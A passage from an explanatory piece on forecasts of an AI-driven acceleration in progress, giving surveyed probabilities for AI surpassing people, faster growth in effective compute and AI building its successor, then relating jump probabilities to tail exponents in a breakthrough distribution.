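| AI vastly better than people two years after matching them | AI researchers, median | 10% |
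| Explosive technological progress within the same two years | AI researchers, median | 20% |
| Effective compute grows three times as fast by 2029 | Experts and superforecasters, August 2025 | 20% and 8% |
| AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 | Jack Clark of Anthropic, May 2026 | 60% |

Only the first row clearly describes a jump. The others could come true through many small advances that reinforce each other. "Effective compute" in the fifth row means computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The upper end of METR's range of estimates for Anthropic's acceleration is already close to three, though for a different measure. Like other recent forecasters, some specialists underestimated how quickly the pace would change. Mowshowitz reports that AI risk researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

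In the illustration, a jump probability also implies a tail exponent. If a jump is an advance of ten times the minimum size and AI makes four breakthroughs a year, a 10% chance of a jump within three years implies an exponent of about 2.1. Forecasts of 5% and 20% imply about 2.4 and 1.7. All three exponents are within the range estimated from a sample of 30 breakthroughs, so a sample of that size could not show which forecast was right.
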